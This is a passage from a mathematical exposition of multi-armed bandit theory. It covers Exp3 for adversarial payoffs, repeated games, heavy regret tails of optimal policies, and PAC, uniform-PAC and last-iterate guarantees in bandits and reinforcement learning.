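A larger gap ε makes each mistake add more regret but makes the good arm easier to find. For two arms, setting ε = √(2/n)/4 gives a lower bound on regret of about √(2n)/16 when n is large. For a million stages, the gap is about 0.00035 and the regret is at least about 88.

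The logarithmic bound holds for a fixed problem as n grows, whereas the square-root bound uses a difficult problem chosen for each n. If we keep the gap at 0.00035 and continue far beyond a million stages, a good policy eventually learns which arm is better, and its regret grows logarithmically. The Lai–Robbins formula doesn't yet describe the regret at a million stages, since it would give about 19,500 for this gap, while a player who always pulled the worse arm would lose only 354.

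### Payoffs chosen by an adversary

Auer and colleagues also remove the assumption that each arm has a fixed distribution. Before play starts, an adversary chooses an arbitrary sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1 for each arm, and the player sees only the payoffs of the arms it pulls. Regret compares the player's total payoff with that of the best single arm in hindsight. An arm's average past payoff need not predict its future payoffs, so the confidence bounds of UCB1 no longer apply.

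Their algorithm Exp3 randomises. It works as follows.

1. Each of the K arms starts with weight 1.
2. With a small probability γ the player picks any arm at random. Otherwise the player picks an arm with probability proportional to its weight.
3. If the chosen arm had total probability p and pays x, the player credits it with x/p and credits the other arms with 0.
4. The player multiplies each weight by exp(γ × credit / K).

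Dividing by p makes up for the stages at which the player does not see an arm's payoff, so the arm's expected credit, given the past, equals the payoff it would have yielded.

The proof bounds the sum of the weights in two ways. The sum is at least the weight of any single arm, so it must grow quickly if some arm has a high total credit. It also cannot grow much faster than the player's own payoffs allow, because the player usually picks arms in proportion to their weights. Comparing the two bounds and averaging over the player's random choices gives an expected regret of at most

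(e − 1)γT + (K ln K)/γ

after T stages. The first term comes from exploration and from errors in the credits, and the second from starting with equal weights. With the best γ, the bound is 2.63√(TK ln K). For two arms and a million stages, this is about 3,100, or 0.3% of the number of stages.

The lower bound √(KT)/20 applies here too, because if the expected regret is at least that large when payoffs are random, it must be at least that large for some fixed sequence of payoffs. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree in their dependence on T and differ by a factor of order √(ln K). The paper left closing this gap as an open problem. Auer and colleagues attribute the change from ln T to √T to the order of the quantifiers rather than to the adversary, since their bound must also hold for payoffs chosen based on T.

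A bound on expected regret does not rule out large regret in a single run. In Exp3, dividing by a small p can make the credits vary so much that the regret in one run might be of order T^(3/4). A modified version, Exp3.P, adds a confidence term to the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order √(KT ln(KT/δ)). The paper then restarts the algorithm with longer and longer horizons and applies the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. This shows that, for any function f(T) that tends to infinity, the regret divided by √(T ln(T) f(T)) tends to zero with probability one.

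These policies can also be used in repeated games. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the *value* v is the highest expected payoff per stage that a player can secure by randomising. Suppose a player knows only its own K actions and the payoffs it receives. With Exp3, its expected payoff per stage over T stages is at least v − 2.63√(K ln K / T). This holds even if the opponent reacts to earlier actions. Dani and Hayes showed that regret against the best arm in hindsight can then be larger, but the bound only requires comparing the player's expected total payoff with that of each fixed action, which the proof for Exp3 still covers.

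### Repeated games from a known list

A player who knows more about the game can replace the square root in the rate with a logarithm. Shimkin and Shwartz (1996), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games Part II*, assume the game is one of finitely many zero-sum games with random payoffs. The player knows the possible games but not which one is being played, while the opponent may know. Both see the payoff and each other's actions after every stage. The loss after n stages is nv minus the player's expected total payoff when the opponent uses the strategy that is worst for the player.

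As in Lai and Robbins's theorem, they consider only strategies whose loss grows more slowly than n^a for every a > 0 in every game on the list. They call another game on the list "bad" for the true game if

- it has a higher value, and
- its payoffs have the same distribution as in the true game as long as both sides play optimally for the true game.

If there is a bad game, the player can rule it out only by sometimes choosing actions that are not optimal for the true game, so the loss is asymptotically at least b ln n. The constant b is the lowest possible ratio of expected loss per stage to information per stage when the opponent plays optimally for the true game. The information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the bad game that is hardest to rule out.

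The two look-alike bandit problems are a simple case, in which the opponent has only one action. Suppose the list contains two problems, the first with arm means 0.6 and 0.5 and the second with arm means 0.6 and 0.7. If the first problem is the true one, the second is bad for it, because pulling arm 1 gives no information about arm 2. So b = 0.1/kl(0.5, 0.7) ≈ 1.15. This constant is smaller than 4.9 because the player need not consider alternatives in which arm 2's mean is just above 0.6. If the second problem is the true one, no game on the list has a higher value, so the loss can stay bounded.

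The proof needs an extra step when there is a real opponent. In the bad game, the opponent can hide the difference by playing as if the other game were the true one. But this may be a mistake that benefits the player, which makes the player's loss at that stage negative. Shimkin and Shwartz therefore have the opponent pretend only until the player starts to profit, then switch to optimal play for the bad game. A player who tests for the bad game too rarely would suffer a large loss against this opponent.

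Their strategies use the same kind of optimism as UCB. *Asymptotically efficient adaptive strategies in repeated games. 1. Certainty equivalence strategies* (1995) introduced a simpler family. In one version, the player keeps every game whose likelihood is within a factor slightly larger than t of the highest likelihood, and plays optimally for the kept game with the highest value. In the bandit example, the player pulls arm 2 until the data make a mean of 0.7 sufficiently unlikely, then pulls arm 1. As the factor grows with t, the player comes to keep the second problem again and goes back to testing arm 2. This strategy's loss is at most of order ln n, but the constant is not always the best possible.

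To attain b, the player also tracks how much information it has collected against the bad games. While the total is below about ln t, the player uses a probing strategy with nearly the lowest loss per unit of information. Otherwise, it uses a strategy whose loss stays bounded if the estimated game is the true one.

The opponent could try to make probing uninformative by departing from optimal play. Both strategies guard against this with a method due to Hannan and Blackwell, which ensures that the player's average payoff approaches at least what the player could have secured by knowing the opponent's action frequencies in advance. An opponent who departs from optimal play for long therefore gives the player extra payoff, which offsets the missing information. The combined strategy attains a loss of b ln n when there are bad games and keeps the loss bounded when there are none.

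The construction assumes that the games on the list have different values, that each has unique optimal strategies, and that actions that can produce a payoff in one game can produce it in all of them. Because the list is finite, one logarithmic bound can cover every game. If the list contained all pairs of arms with means between 0 and 1, the two means could be arbitrarily close, and no bound over the whole list could grow more slowly than √n.

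## How can a policy lose almost nothing with probability one and a great deal on average?

On the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, the pseudo-regret of a g-forcing policy with g(n) = ln ln n grows like 0.1 ln ln n with probability one. Lai and Robbins proved that, for a large class of policies, the expected regret is at least 4.9 ln n in the limit. Around stage 530 million, the first formula gives a loss of 0.3 and the second a loss of 98.

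The two results are compatible because the almost sure limit describes what eventually happens in each run, while the expected regret at a given stage includes runs that have not settled by then. Under this g-forcing policy, those runs lose so much that the expected regret at stage 530 million is more than 1.6 million.

### An unlucky start

The player pulls each arm once, then makes a forced pull whenever an arm has had fewer than ln ln t pulls. Since ln ln t passes 1, 2 and 3 at about t = 15, t = 1,618 and t = 5.3 × 10⁸, forced pulls are extremely rare.

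Suppose the better arm returns 0 on its first pull and the worse arm returns 1. The worse arm's average then stays above 0, so it leads at least until the better arm returns a 1. Until then, the better arm gets only its forced pulls, after about stages 15 and 1,618. If both return 0, the player stays on the worse arm until the next forced pull, after about stage 5.3 × 10⁸. This start has probability 0.4³ × 0.5 = 0.032, and the loss by then is about 53 million. These runs alone add about 1.7 million to the expected regret.

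The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failures. Each row refers to the stage n at which the next forced pull is due.

| Failures of the better arm | Probability | Stage n | Expected regret is at least | 0.1 ln ln n | 4.9 ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1,618 | 13 | 0.2 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 5.3 × 10⁸ | 1.7 million | 0.3 | 98 |
| 4 | 0.0128 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.4 | 268 |

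For large n, these runs give an expected regret of at least about 0.02n/(ln n)^0.92, which is almost linear, so Lai and Robbins's theorem does not cover the policy.

A player with this bad start eventually recovers with probability one, but recovery can take a very long time. If the better arm yields 1 on its fourth pull, its average rises only to 0.25, still far below the worse arm's average of about 0.5. The player then continues with the worse arm until about stage 5.1 × 10²³. The pseudo-regret cannot come close to 0.1 ln ln n until ln ln n is close to the number of times the player has pulled the worse arm, which is at least 530 million. Runs like these illustrate Cowan and Katehakis's warning that the slow growth may begin only after an impractically long time.

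### Uniform integrability

*Uniform integrability* rules out such a difference between runs and averages. A sequence of non-negative random quantities X(1), X(2), … is uniformly integrable if, for every ε > 0, there is a single level c such that, for every n, the runs with X(n) > c contribute less than ε to the mean of X(n). This prevents rare runs with huge values from accounting for a lasting part of the mean. If X(n) converges almost surely and all the means are finite, the means converge to the finite mean of the limit if and only if the sequence is uniformly integrable.

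Here X(n) is the pseudo-regret divided by ln ln n. It converges to 0.1 almost surely, but its mean at stage 5.3 × 10⁸ is more than 500,000. The probability that a run is still stuck at stage n tends to zero, roughly like 1/(ln n)^0.92, so each run eventually stops being stuck. But the loss in a stuck run grows in proportion to n, faster than the probability falls, so the average loss still grows.

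The pseudo-regret divided by n, by contrast, is uniformly integrable, because it never exceeds 0.1. Cowan and Katehakis point out that Robbins used uniform integrability, for arms with rewards of 0 or 1, to conclude from his almost sure result that the expected regret per stage tends to zero. The same conclusion holds for the ln ln n policy, but an expected regret per stage that tends to zero still allows the total expected regret to grow almost linearly.

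Forced exploration is not the only source of such runs. Cowan, Honda and Katehakis (2018), in *Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances*, study arms whose payoffs follow normal distributions with unknown means and variances. Burnetas and Katehakis had proposed pulling each arm twice and then always pulling the arm with the highest value of

average payoff + S × √(n^(2/k) − 1),

where k is the number of times the player has pulled the arm and S is the standard deviation of its payoffs so far. They conjectured a probability bound that would have made this policy asymptotically optimal. Cowan and colleagues show that the conjecture is false and that the policy's expected regret is at least of order √n.

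The order √n comes from runs in which the best arm's first two payoffs are low and nearly equal. After two pulls, the added term is about S√n. If S is below a small multiple of 1/√n, the term stays too small for the player to return to the arm by stage n. This happens with probability of order 1/√n and leads to regret of order n. More initial pulls reduce the expected regret, but with ten per arm it is still at least of order n^(1/10).

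If the exponent uses k − 2 instead of k and each arm starts with three pulls, the policy attains the best possible constant multiplying ln n. The change hardly matters for an arm with many pulls, but for an arm with only three, the added term becomes about S × n, so the arm stays neglected only if its three payoffs are almost identical.

### Rate-optimal policies also have bad runs

A policy with logarithmic expected regret must have bad runs less often than the ln ln n policy. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a regret above x is at most the expected regret divided by x, so the probability of losing a fixed share of T stages is at most of order (ln T)/T. Fan and Glynn (2023) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that many of the best policies come close to this bound.

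They consider policies that attain Lai and Robbins's constant for every combination of arms in a given family of payoff distributions. For many continuous families, including normal distributions with known variance, they show that

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for all x between T^a and cT, where R(T) is the pseudo-regret, a is any number between 0 and 1, and c is a suitable constant. The symbol ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms tends to 1, so the probabilities may differ by factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. The Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean, also has a tail proportional to 1/x. The regret has a "truncated" Cauchy tail because it cannot exceed the largest gap times T.

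Such a tail can occur with logarithmic expected regret. If the probability of losing more than x were exactly proportional to 1/x, losses between 100 and 1,000 would contribute as much to the mean as losses between 1,000 and 10,000. The number of these tenfold ranges grows like ln T, so the mean would too.

Most runs lose much less. For normal arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.1, Fan and Glynn cite results showing that the pseudo-regret of Thompson sampling and of UCB, divided by ln T, tends to 20 almost surely. Over a million stages, this amounts to a loss of about 276, with a typical spread of about 105 by the accompanying central limit theorem, compared with a loss of 100,000 for a run that stays on the worse arm.

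The almost sure limit and the limit of the mean agree here, since Lai and Robbins's constant is also 20. The regret divided by ln T is therefore uniformly integrable, but its higher powers are not. Fan and Glynn prove that, for every p > 1, the mean of R(T)^p grows at least roughly as fast as T^(p−1). Taking p = 2, the standard deviation of the regret grows at least nearly as fast as √T, although the spread of typical runs grows only like √(ln T).

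### How a good policy abandons the better arm

Normal arms with variance 1 show where the exponent −1 comes from. At stage t, a simple UCB policy gives an arm pulled s times an index equal to its average payoff plus √(2 ln t / s). If the better arm's first payoff is more than √(2 ln T) below the worse arm's mean, its index is still below that mean at stage T, and the player may not pull it again before then. For a million stages, √(2 ln T) is about 5.3. The probability of such a low payoff is about 1/T, apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of T.

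Fan and Glynn prove the general result by a change of measure, the method used to prove the logarithmic lower bound. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the means of the better and worse arms, and let d(p, q) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the payoff distributions with means p and q.

1. Consider a second problem in which arm 1 has a mean z below μ₂. Arm 2 is now the better arm, so a policy that attains Lai and Robbins's constant pulls arm 1 only about ln T / d(z, μ₂) times in T stages, with probability tending to 1.
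2. Each of these pulls makes the run less probable in the true problem than in the second one. The logarithm of the ratio falls by d(z, μ₁) per pull on average, for a total of about ln T × d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂).
3. The true problem therefore produces runs of this kind with a probability of at least about T^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂)). In these runs the player uses the worse arm almost all the time.
4. The choice of z is free, so the best bound comes from the z with the smallest ratio d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂).

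For normal arms, the ratio is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))², which tends to 1 as z tends to −∞. Markov's inequality rules out a higher probability, so the exponent is exactly −1.

A player is much less likely to lose a lot by overestimating the worse arm. Each pull of that arm brings a new payoff that helps correct the estimate, so a large loss would take a number of unusually high payoffs proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn confirm that, in runs with large regret, the averages of the worse arms are close to their true means. In those runs, the player has underestimated the best arm and stopped collecting the data that would correct the error.

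For arms that pay 0 or 1, the ratio is smallest as z tends to 0, which corresponds to a series of failures. With means 0.6 and 0.5, it tends to ln 0.4 / ln 0.5 ≈ 1.32, so the tail exponent is about −1.32 and the tail is lighter than 1/x. In a simple version of KL-UCB, a policy that bases its confidence bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an arm with N failures and no successes has index 1 − t^(−1/N). If the better arm starts with 20 failures, its index stays below 0.5 for a million stages. This start has probability 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million, and adds only about 0.001 to the expected regret. The exponent moves towards −1 as the means get closer, and is about −1.03 for means 0.51 and 0.5.

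The same argument shows how much forced exploration a g-forcing policy needs. With g(t) = c ln t, the better arm may receive only about c ln n pulls in n stages. The probability that its average stays just below 0.5 throughout those pulls is roughly n^(−c/49), because kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 1/49. If c is less than 49, the expected regret therefore grows at least about as fast as n^(1−c/49). So even g(t) = ln t grows far too slowly to give logarithmic expected regret, although the almost sure pseudo-regret is only 0.1 ln n. The threshold of 49 ln n forced pulls is also the Lai–Robbins minimum for the worse arm.

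### When the player knows less about the payoffs

Fan and Glynn prove matching upper and lower bounds for KL-UCB in families with a single unknown parameter, such as arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, give the first upper bounds on the regret tail for asymptotically optimal policies in much broader classes. One class contains all reward distributions on a fixed interval. Another allows unbounded rewards but assumes a known bound on the mean of |X|^(1+ε) for some ε > 0, where X is the reward.

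Their policy, a generalised version of KL_inf-UCB, sets each arm's index to the highest mean among all distributions in the class that are close enough to that arm's observed payoffs. They show that it attains the best possible constant for the expected regret, and that the probability of pulling the second-best arm more than x times falls at least about as fast as 1/x. For the third-best arm the bound is 1/x², and so on, because the player must underestimate every better arm to pull a worse one that often.

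For the second-best arm and x of order T^a, Markov's inequality already gives the exponent −1. The new theorem also covers much smaller values of x, down to slightly more than ln T, and gives the faster decay for the other arms.

In these broad classes, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. If the player knows only that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the lower bound for the 0.6 and 0.5 arms still has exponent −1.32, while the upper bound has exponent −1. The rate 1/x can be too pessimistic, since an arm that always pays 1 can't have an unlucky start. Panda and Agrawal close the gap when all payoffs belong to a known finite set, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. For general bounded payoffs, they leave the exact exponent open.

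### Slightly wrong assumptions

A tail of 1/x is barely light enough to keep expected regret logarithmic, so a small error in the player's assumptions can make it grow faster. Suppose a UCB policy for normal arms assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is v > 1. The player still abandons the better arm only if its first payoff is about √(2 ln T) too low. That shortfall is now only √(2 ln T)/√v standard deviations, so its probability is about T^(−1/v) instead of 1/T.

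Fan and Glynn prove that this is the correct exponent for KL-UCB and state that it also holds for Thompson sampling. If v exceeds 1, the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1−1/v). This rate is about T^0.09 when the variance is 10% above the assumed value, and about √T when it is twice the assumed value.

Dependence between successive payoffs can have a similar effect, even if each payoff on its own has the assumed distribution. Fan and Glynn consider normal payoffs, each having correlation β with the previous one from the same arm. The probability of a regret proportional to T is then at least about T^(−(1−β)/(1+β)). For β = 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, so expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3).

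They also give an example with payoffs of 0 and 1, where the best arm has mean 0.8 and the next 0.7. With independent payoffs, the exponent is −1.34. But if the best arm wins with probability 0.85 after a win and 0.6 after a loss, which leaves its mean at 0.8, the exponent is −0.76. The expected regret then grows at least about as fast as T^0.24, because losing streaks are more common than the policy is designed for.

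### Buying a lighter tail

More exploration makes the bad runs rarer. Fan and Glynn multiply the logarithm in KL-UCB's confidence bound by 1 + b, for some b > 0. The probability that the regret exceeds x then falls at least about as fast as x^(−(1+b)), while the leading term of the expected regret is multiplied by 1 + b. For the normal arms with a gap of 0.1, setting b = 1 raises the leading term after a million stages from about 276 to 553 and changes the tail from 1/x to 1/x². This setting also keeps the expected regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

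No policy can get this improvement with less exploration. If the probability of a regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) in every problem of a class, the policy must pull each worse arm, on average, at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires. With b = 0, the argument gives another proof of the Lai–Robbins bound, because a policy that explored less than the bound requires in one problem would have a tail heavier than 1/x in another, and its expected regret there would grow like a power of T.

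Even with a large b, the probability of a very large loss falls only like a power of T. To make it fall exponentially, the player has to give up logarithmic expected regret, as Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) find in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*.

Two numbers, α and β, describe a policy, where α is at least 1/2 and β is at most α. The policy's expected regret grows no faster than about T^β in any fixed problem, and no faster than about T^α in the worst problem for each T. For large enough x, the lowest achievable probability that regret exceeds x is about e^(−E). Apart from logarithmic factors, E has the following order.

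| | Player knows T | Player does not know T |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed problem | T^β | x^β |
| Worst problem | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^β | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^β |

With α = β = 1/2, for example, the probability of losing a fixed share of the stages falls like e^(−c√T) for some constant c. The expected regret in a fixed problem then grows like √T instead of ln T, up to logarithmic factors.

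The lower bounds again come from a change of measure. Suppose an arm is bad in one problem and good in another. If the expected regret in the first problem is of order T^β, the player pulls the arm only about T^β times there. In the second problem, the arm therefore produces a misleading series of payoffs of that length with probability about e^(−cT^β).

Simchi-Levi and colleagues attain these rates with a version of *successive elimination*. The player pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. The player can lose a lot by dropping the best arm or by keeping a bad arm too long. Wider intervals make the player less likely to drop the best arm but slower to drop bad ones. For a fixed problem, the intervals have a width of order √(T^β ln T / n) after n pulls, so the player needs about T^β times as many pulls to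 drop a bad arm as with the usual √(ln T / n). A second formula makes the intervals narrower after many pulls, which limits the loss when the gap is very small.

Knowing T helps because the player can explore enough at the start for the whole period. A player who doesn't know T must play the same way whatever T is. Being misled for a number of stages proportional to x is then enough to lose more than x, and the pseudo-regret never falls afterwards. If x = T^(3/4) and β = 1/2, the exponent E in a fixed problem is of order √T for a player who knows T, but only T^(3/8) for one who doesn't.

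## Can one policy limit both the number of mistakes and the total loss?

One policy can limit both with a probability as close to 1 as the player likes. Some policies make only finitely many mistakes of any given size and, in the same runs, lose no more than about √T in T stages. But if a policy has a finite limit on its mistakes in every two-armed bandit problem, its expected regret, which is the average loss over all runs, grows in proportion to T in at least one of them. A randomised policy can avoid this conflict, but only if a mistake is defined as giving a bad action a high probability rather than choosing one.

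### One sequence of shortfalls

Let Δ(t) be the *shortfall* at stage t, the best achievable expected payoff minus the expected payoff of the player's action. In a bandit problem, this is the gap of the arm the player pulls.

Dann and colleagues study *episodic reinforcement learning*, in which the player plays a series of episodes, each H steps long. At each step the player sees a state, takes an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state at random. Before each episode the player fixes a plan that assigns an action to every state and step. The shortfall of an episode is how much lower the plan's expected total payoff is than the best plan's. A bandit problem is the special case with one state and one step, so the results below apply to both.

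Let N(ε) be the number of stages in the infinite run at which the shortfall exceeds ε, and let R(T) be the pseudo-regret, the sum of the first T shortfalls. Three kinds of bound summarise the sequence of shortfalls in different ways.

- A *PAC bound* fixes one ε and limits N(ε) with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A *high-probability regret bound* limits R(T) with probability at least 1 − δ, either for a single T or, in its uniform version, for all T at once.
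- A *uniform-PAC bound* limits N(ε) for all ε > 0 at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Dann and colleagues require the PAC and uniform-PAC limits to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and ln(1/δ).

For the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, N(ε) is the number of pulls of the worse arm over the infinite run if ε is below 0.1, and zero otherwise. R(T) is 0.1 times the number of pulls of the worse arm up to stage T. Because a limit on R(T) can grow with T, a regret bound of order ln T allows infinitely many mistakes.

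### Why finitely many mistakes conflict with low expected regret

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm has both a finite PAC bound for small ε and sublinear expected regret (growing more slowly than T) in all two-armed problems with payoffs of 0 and 1. The proof uses the two look-alike problems from the derivation of the logarithmic lower bound. Arm 1 has mean 0.6 in both problems, while arm 2 has mean 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other.

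1. Suppose the player has a PAC bound for some ε below 0.1. When arm 2 has mean 0.5, the player then pulls it at most N times in the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Take any history of T stages with at most N pulls of arm 2, and change that arm's mean from 0.5 to 0.7. Each win on arm 2 multiplies the probability of the history by 1.4, and each loss multiplies it by 0.6. The player's own choices again cancel out, so the history is at least 0.6^N times as probable as before.
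3. So when arm 2 has mean 0.7, the player still pulls it at most N times with probability at least 0.6^N × (1 − δ). In those runs the player loses 0.1 at all but N stages.
4. The expected regret is at least 0.1 × (T − N) × 0.6^N × (1 − δ), which grows in proportion to T.

With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 570 after a million stages. With N = 100, the loss the proof guarantees is less than 10^(−23) per stage, too small to matter in any application. The theorem rules out a combination of guarantees over unlimited time, but the actual loss depends on how often the policy fails.

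The player who abandons the better arm can still satisfy the PAC bound, because the bound may fail with probability δ. If the player knows T in advance, they can set δ = 1/T so that the runs where the bound fails add at most 0.1 to the expected regret, but no single δ works for all T.

### Counting risky choices instead of bad ones

Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that this theorem assumes deterministic policies. For a randomised policy, they define the shortfall at a stage as the average over the player's random choice. A player who pulls the 0.5 arm with probability 1/t at stage t has a shortfall of 0.1/t. For ε = 0.01, this player makes only nine mistakes, at stages 1 to 9, but almost surely pulls that arm infinitely often.

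Most of the proof above also covers randomised players, since their random choices have the same probabilities in both problems. So any player with sublinear expected regret in every problem must almost surely pull the worse arm infinitely often. But those pulls no longer count as mistakes if the player gave each one only a small probability beforehand.

With this definition, Sukenik and Merlis show that randomised policies can have near-optimal expected regret and a finite PAC bound for every ε. Their main example is Thompson sampling. They bound the *expected* number of mistakes, which has three consequences:

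- If the expected number is finite for every ε, the shortfall tends to zero almost surely, not just with probability 1 − δ.
- If it is at most C/ε², the expected regret is at most 2√(CT).
- By Markov's inequality, dividing the expected number by δ gives a PAC bound. This grows like 1/δ, which is much faster than the usual ln(1/δ).

No deterministic policy can have a finite expected number of mistakes in every problem and for every ε. Its average shortfall equals its actual shortfall, and known lower bounds imply that it pulls the worse arm infinitely many times on average.

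Whether the new definition is suitable depends on the application. In a drug trial with Thompson sampling, infinitely many patients would get the worse drug, but the risk to each later patient would be tiny. A doctor who wants to limit the number of badly treated patients would still have to count actual treatments, and the conflict remains for that count. Below, a mistake is again an actual choice unless stated otherwise.

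### Conversions that fail

Dann and colleagues also ask when one kind of bound implies another. As counterexamples, they construct artificial players that meet one bound in a particular problem but violate the other.

A player who always pulls the 0.5 arm meets every PAC bound for ε = 0.1, since no shortfall exceeds 0.1, but loses 0.1 at every stage. Similarly, Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have found a plan within ε of the best.

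A PAC bound does limit the regret at one particular time. Suppose that no shortfall exceeds 1 and that at most 1/ε² of them exceed ε. Then the regret after T stages is at most

1/ε² + εT.

For a given T, the bound is smallest when ε = (2/T)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9 × T^(2/3). After a million stages, the bound is about 18,900, compared with 1,000 for √T. The rate cannot be improved, because a player may lose 1 at each of the first 1/ε² stages and exactly ε at each later one. If that player continues beyond the chosen T with the same ε, the regret grows linearly.

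**From regret to PAC.** Suppose a player pulls the 0.5 arm at stages 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the 0.6 arm otherwise. The regret after a million stages is 0.7, but the player never stops making mistakes. Spacing the mistakes far enough apart keeps regret within any bound that tends to infinity, however slowly, while the number of mistakes is still infinite.

Regret can be zero with high probability and still have a mean that grows linearly with the number of stages, T. Suppose a player picks one arm before the first stage and pulls it forever, picking the worse arm with probability δ. If the worse arm earns 0.1 less per pull on average, the regret is zero with probability 1 − δ, but its mean is 0.1δT.

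In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work from 2018 to 2025, Steier (2025) remarks that sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees. The second counterexample contradicts this if PAC refers to the number of mistakes. But Steier also uses the term for a task in which the player experiments for a limited time and then recommends one plan, and the conversion works there. If the player recommends the choice it made at a stage picked at random from the first T, its expected shortfall is the expected regret divided by T. UCB1's expected regret on the 0.6 and 0.5 arms is at most 1,106 after a million stages, so this method recommends the worse arm with probability at most about 1.1%.

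### From a uniform-PAC bound to √T regret

A uniform-PAC bound implies both a PAC bound for every ε and a high-probability regret bound. To derive the regret bound, suppose that N(ε) is at most C/ε² for every ε in the same run. Sort the first T shortfalls from largest to smallest, and let D(k) be the kth largest. For any ε below D(k), at least k shortfalls exceed ε, so k ≤ C/ε². This holds for ε arbitrarily close to D(k), and therefore

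D(k) ≤ √(C/k).

The largest shortfall is at most √C, the fourth largest at most half that, and the hundredth largest at most a tenth. The order in which they occur doesn't matter. Adding them up gives

R(T) ≤ √C × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2√(CT).

An ordinary PAC bound limits the sorted shortfalls at only one level, ε. All shortfalls after the first C/ε² may be as large as ε, which is why the resulting regret bound is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. Dann and colleagues prove the result by integrating over ε and allow for logarithmic factors, which carry over to the regret bound.

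The shortfall also converges to zero in these runs, because for each ε it exceeds ε at only finitely many stages. This convergence is guaranteed with probability at least 1 − δ, which is weaker than almost sure convergence.

In a problem with a fixed gap, the total loss stays bounded. For the 0.6 and 0.5 arms, a limit of C/ε² mistakes allows at most 100C pulls of the worse arm, so the total loss over the infinite run is at most 10C. This is consistent with Lai and Robbins's logarithmic lower bound, which applies to expected regret and so includes the runs in which the uniform-PAC bound fails.

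### Confidence widths that let an arm go

A uniform-PAC bound requires a player to keep using new data forever and still be able to abandon a bad arm. Of the two confidence widths compared earlier, only the one based on the iterated logarithm of an arm's own number of pulls allows both.

Suppose the two arms always pay exactly 0.6 and 0.5, but the player does not know this. UCB1 returns to the worse arm whenever that arm's bonus, which is √(2 ln t / n) at stage t after n pulls, exceeds the better arm's bonus by more than 0.1. In the long run, it pulls the worse arm about 200 ln t times. That is about 2,500 pulls after a million stages and 4,100 after a billion, and the number keeps growing.

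Now replace the bonus with

√((ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n),

as in a version of the policy lil'UCB, named after the law of the iterated logarithm. With δ = 0.05, the bonus falls below 0.1 at the 666th pull. After that, the worse arm's index is less than 0.6 and never changes, so the player never pulls the arm again.

Dann and colleagues use a width of this kind in UBEV, the first algorithm for reinforcement learning with a non-trivial uniform-PAC bound. Before each episode, the player computes the plan with the highest payoff that the confidence intervals allow. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε is of order

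SAH⁴/ε²

for small ε, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound of order SAH³/ε² shows that at most one factor of H could be saved. The corresponding regret grows like H²√(SAT).

The width also affected how fast the algorithms learned in Dann and colleagues' experiments on randomly generated problems with 5, 50 or 200 states. UCBVI learned more slowly than UBEV, and the main difference between them is that UCBVI's width includes a logarithm of the total number of episodes. Some older PAC algorithms were too cautious to test as published. Dann and colleagues shortened the waiting times of one of them, UCFH, by a factor of a million, because otherwise it would not have changed its plan once in ten million episodes, even with five states.

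Later work has extended uniform-PAC bounds to problems with too many states to list. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a bound of order d²H⁶/ε² when actions have deterministic effects and the value of every plan is a linear function of d known features. If the values are only approximately linear, the bound applies only to shortfalls above a threshold that depends on the approximation error. Steier lists extending such bounds to more flexible models, such as kernel methods and over-parameterised networks, under conditions that one can check from data, as an open problem. Existing results assume that the model class is closed under the step-by-step calculation of values, which one can rarely verify.

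### A limit on every stage

A uniform-PAC bound limits the number of large mistakes but not when they happen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that a policy may therefore still make a very bad choice after millions of stages. In a clinical trial, by contrast, later patients should benefit from the data on earlier ones. They propose a *uniform last-iterate guarantee*, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

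Δ(t) ≤ F(δ, t) at every stage t,

where F is a power of 1/t multiplied by logarithmic factors.

The best possible power for the shortfall is t^(−1/2). If the shortfall always fell faster, its sum, the regret, would grow more slowly than √T in every problem, which the lower bound for difficult bandit problems rules out. A lemma in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same limit for individual rounds. In a family of problems with different best arms, the probability of choosing a worse arm stays above a fixed level until a round of order 1/ε², where ε is the target accuracy.

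If a policy's shortfall at stage t is guaranteed to be at most of order t^(−1/2), then it cannot exceed ε after about stage 1/ε², so the policy also has a uniform-PAC bound of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The converse is false, because lil'UCB has such a uniform-PAC bound without the t^(−1/2) guarantee.

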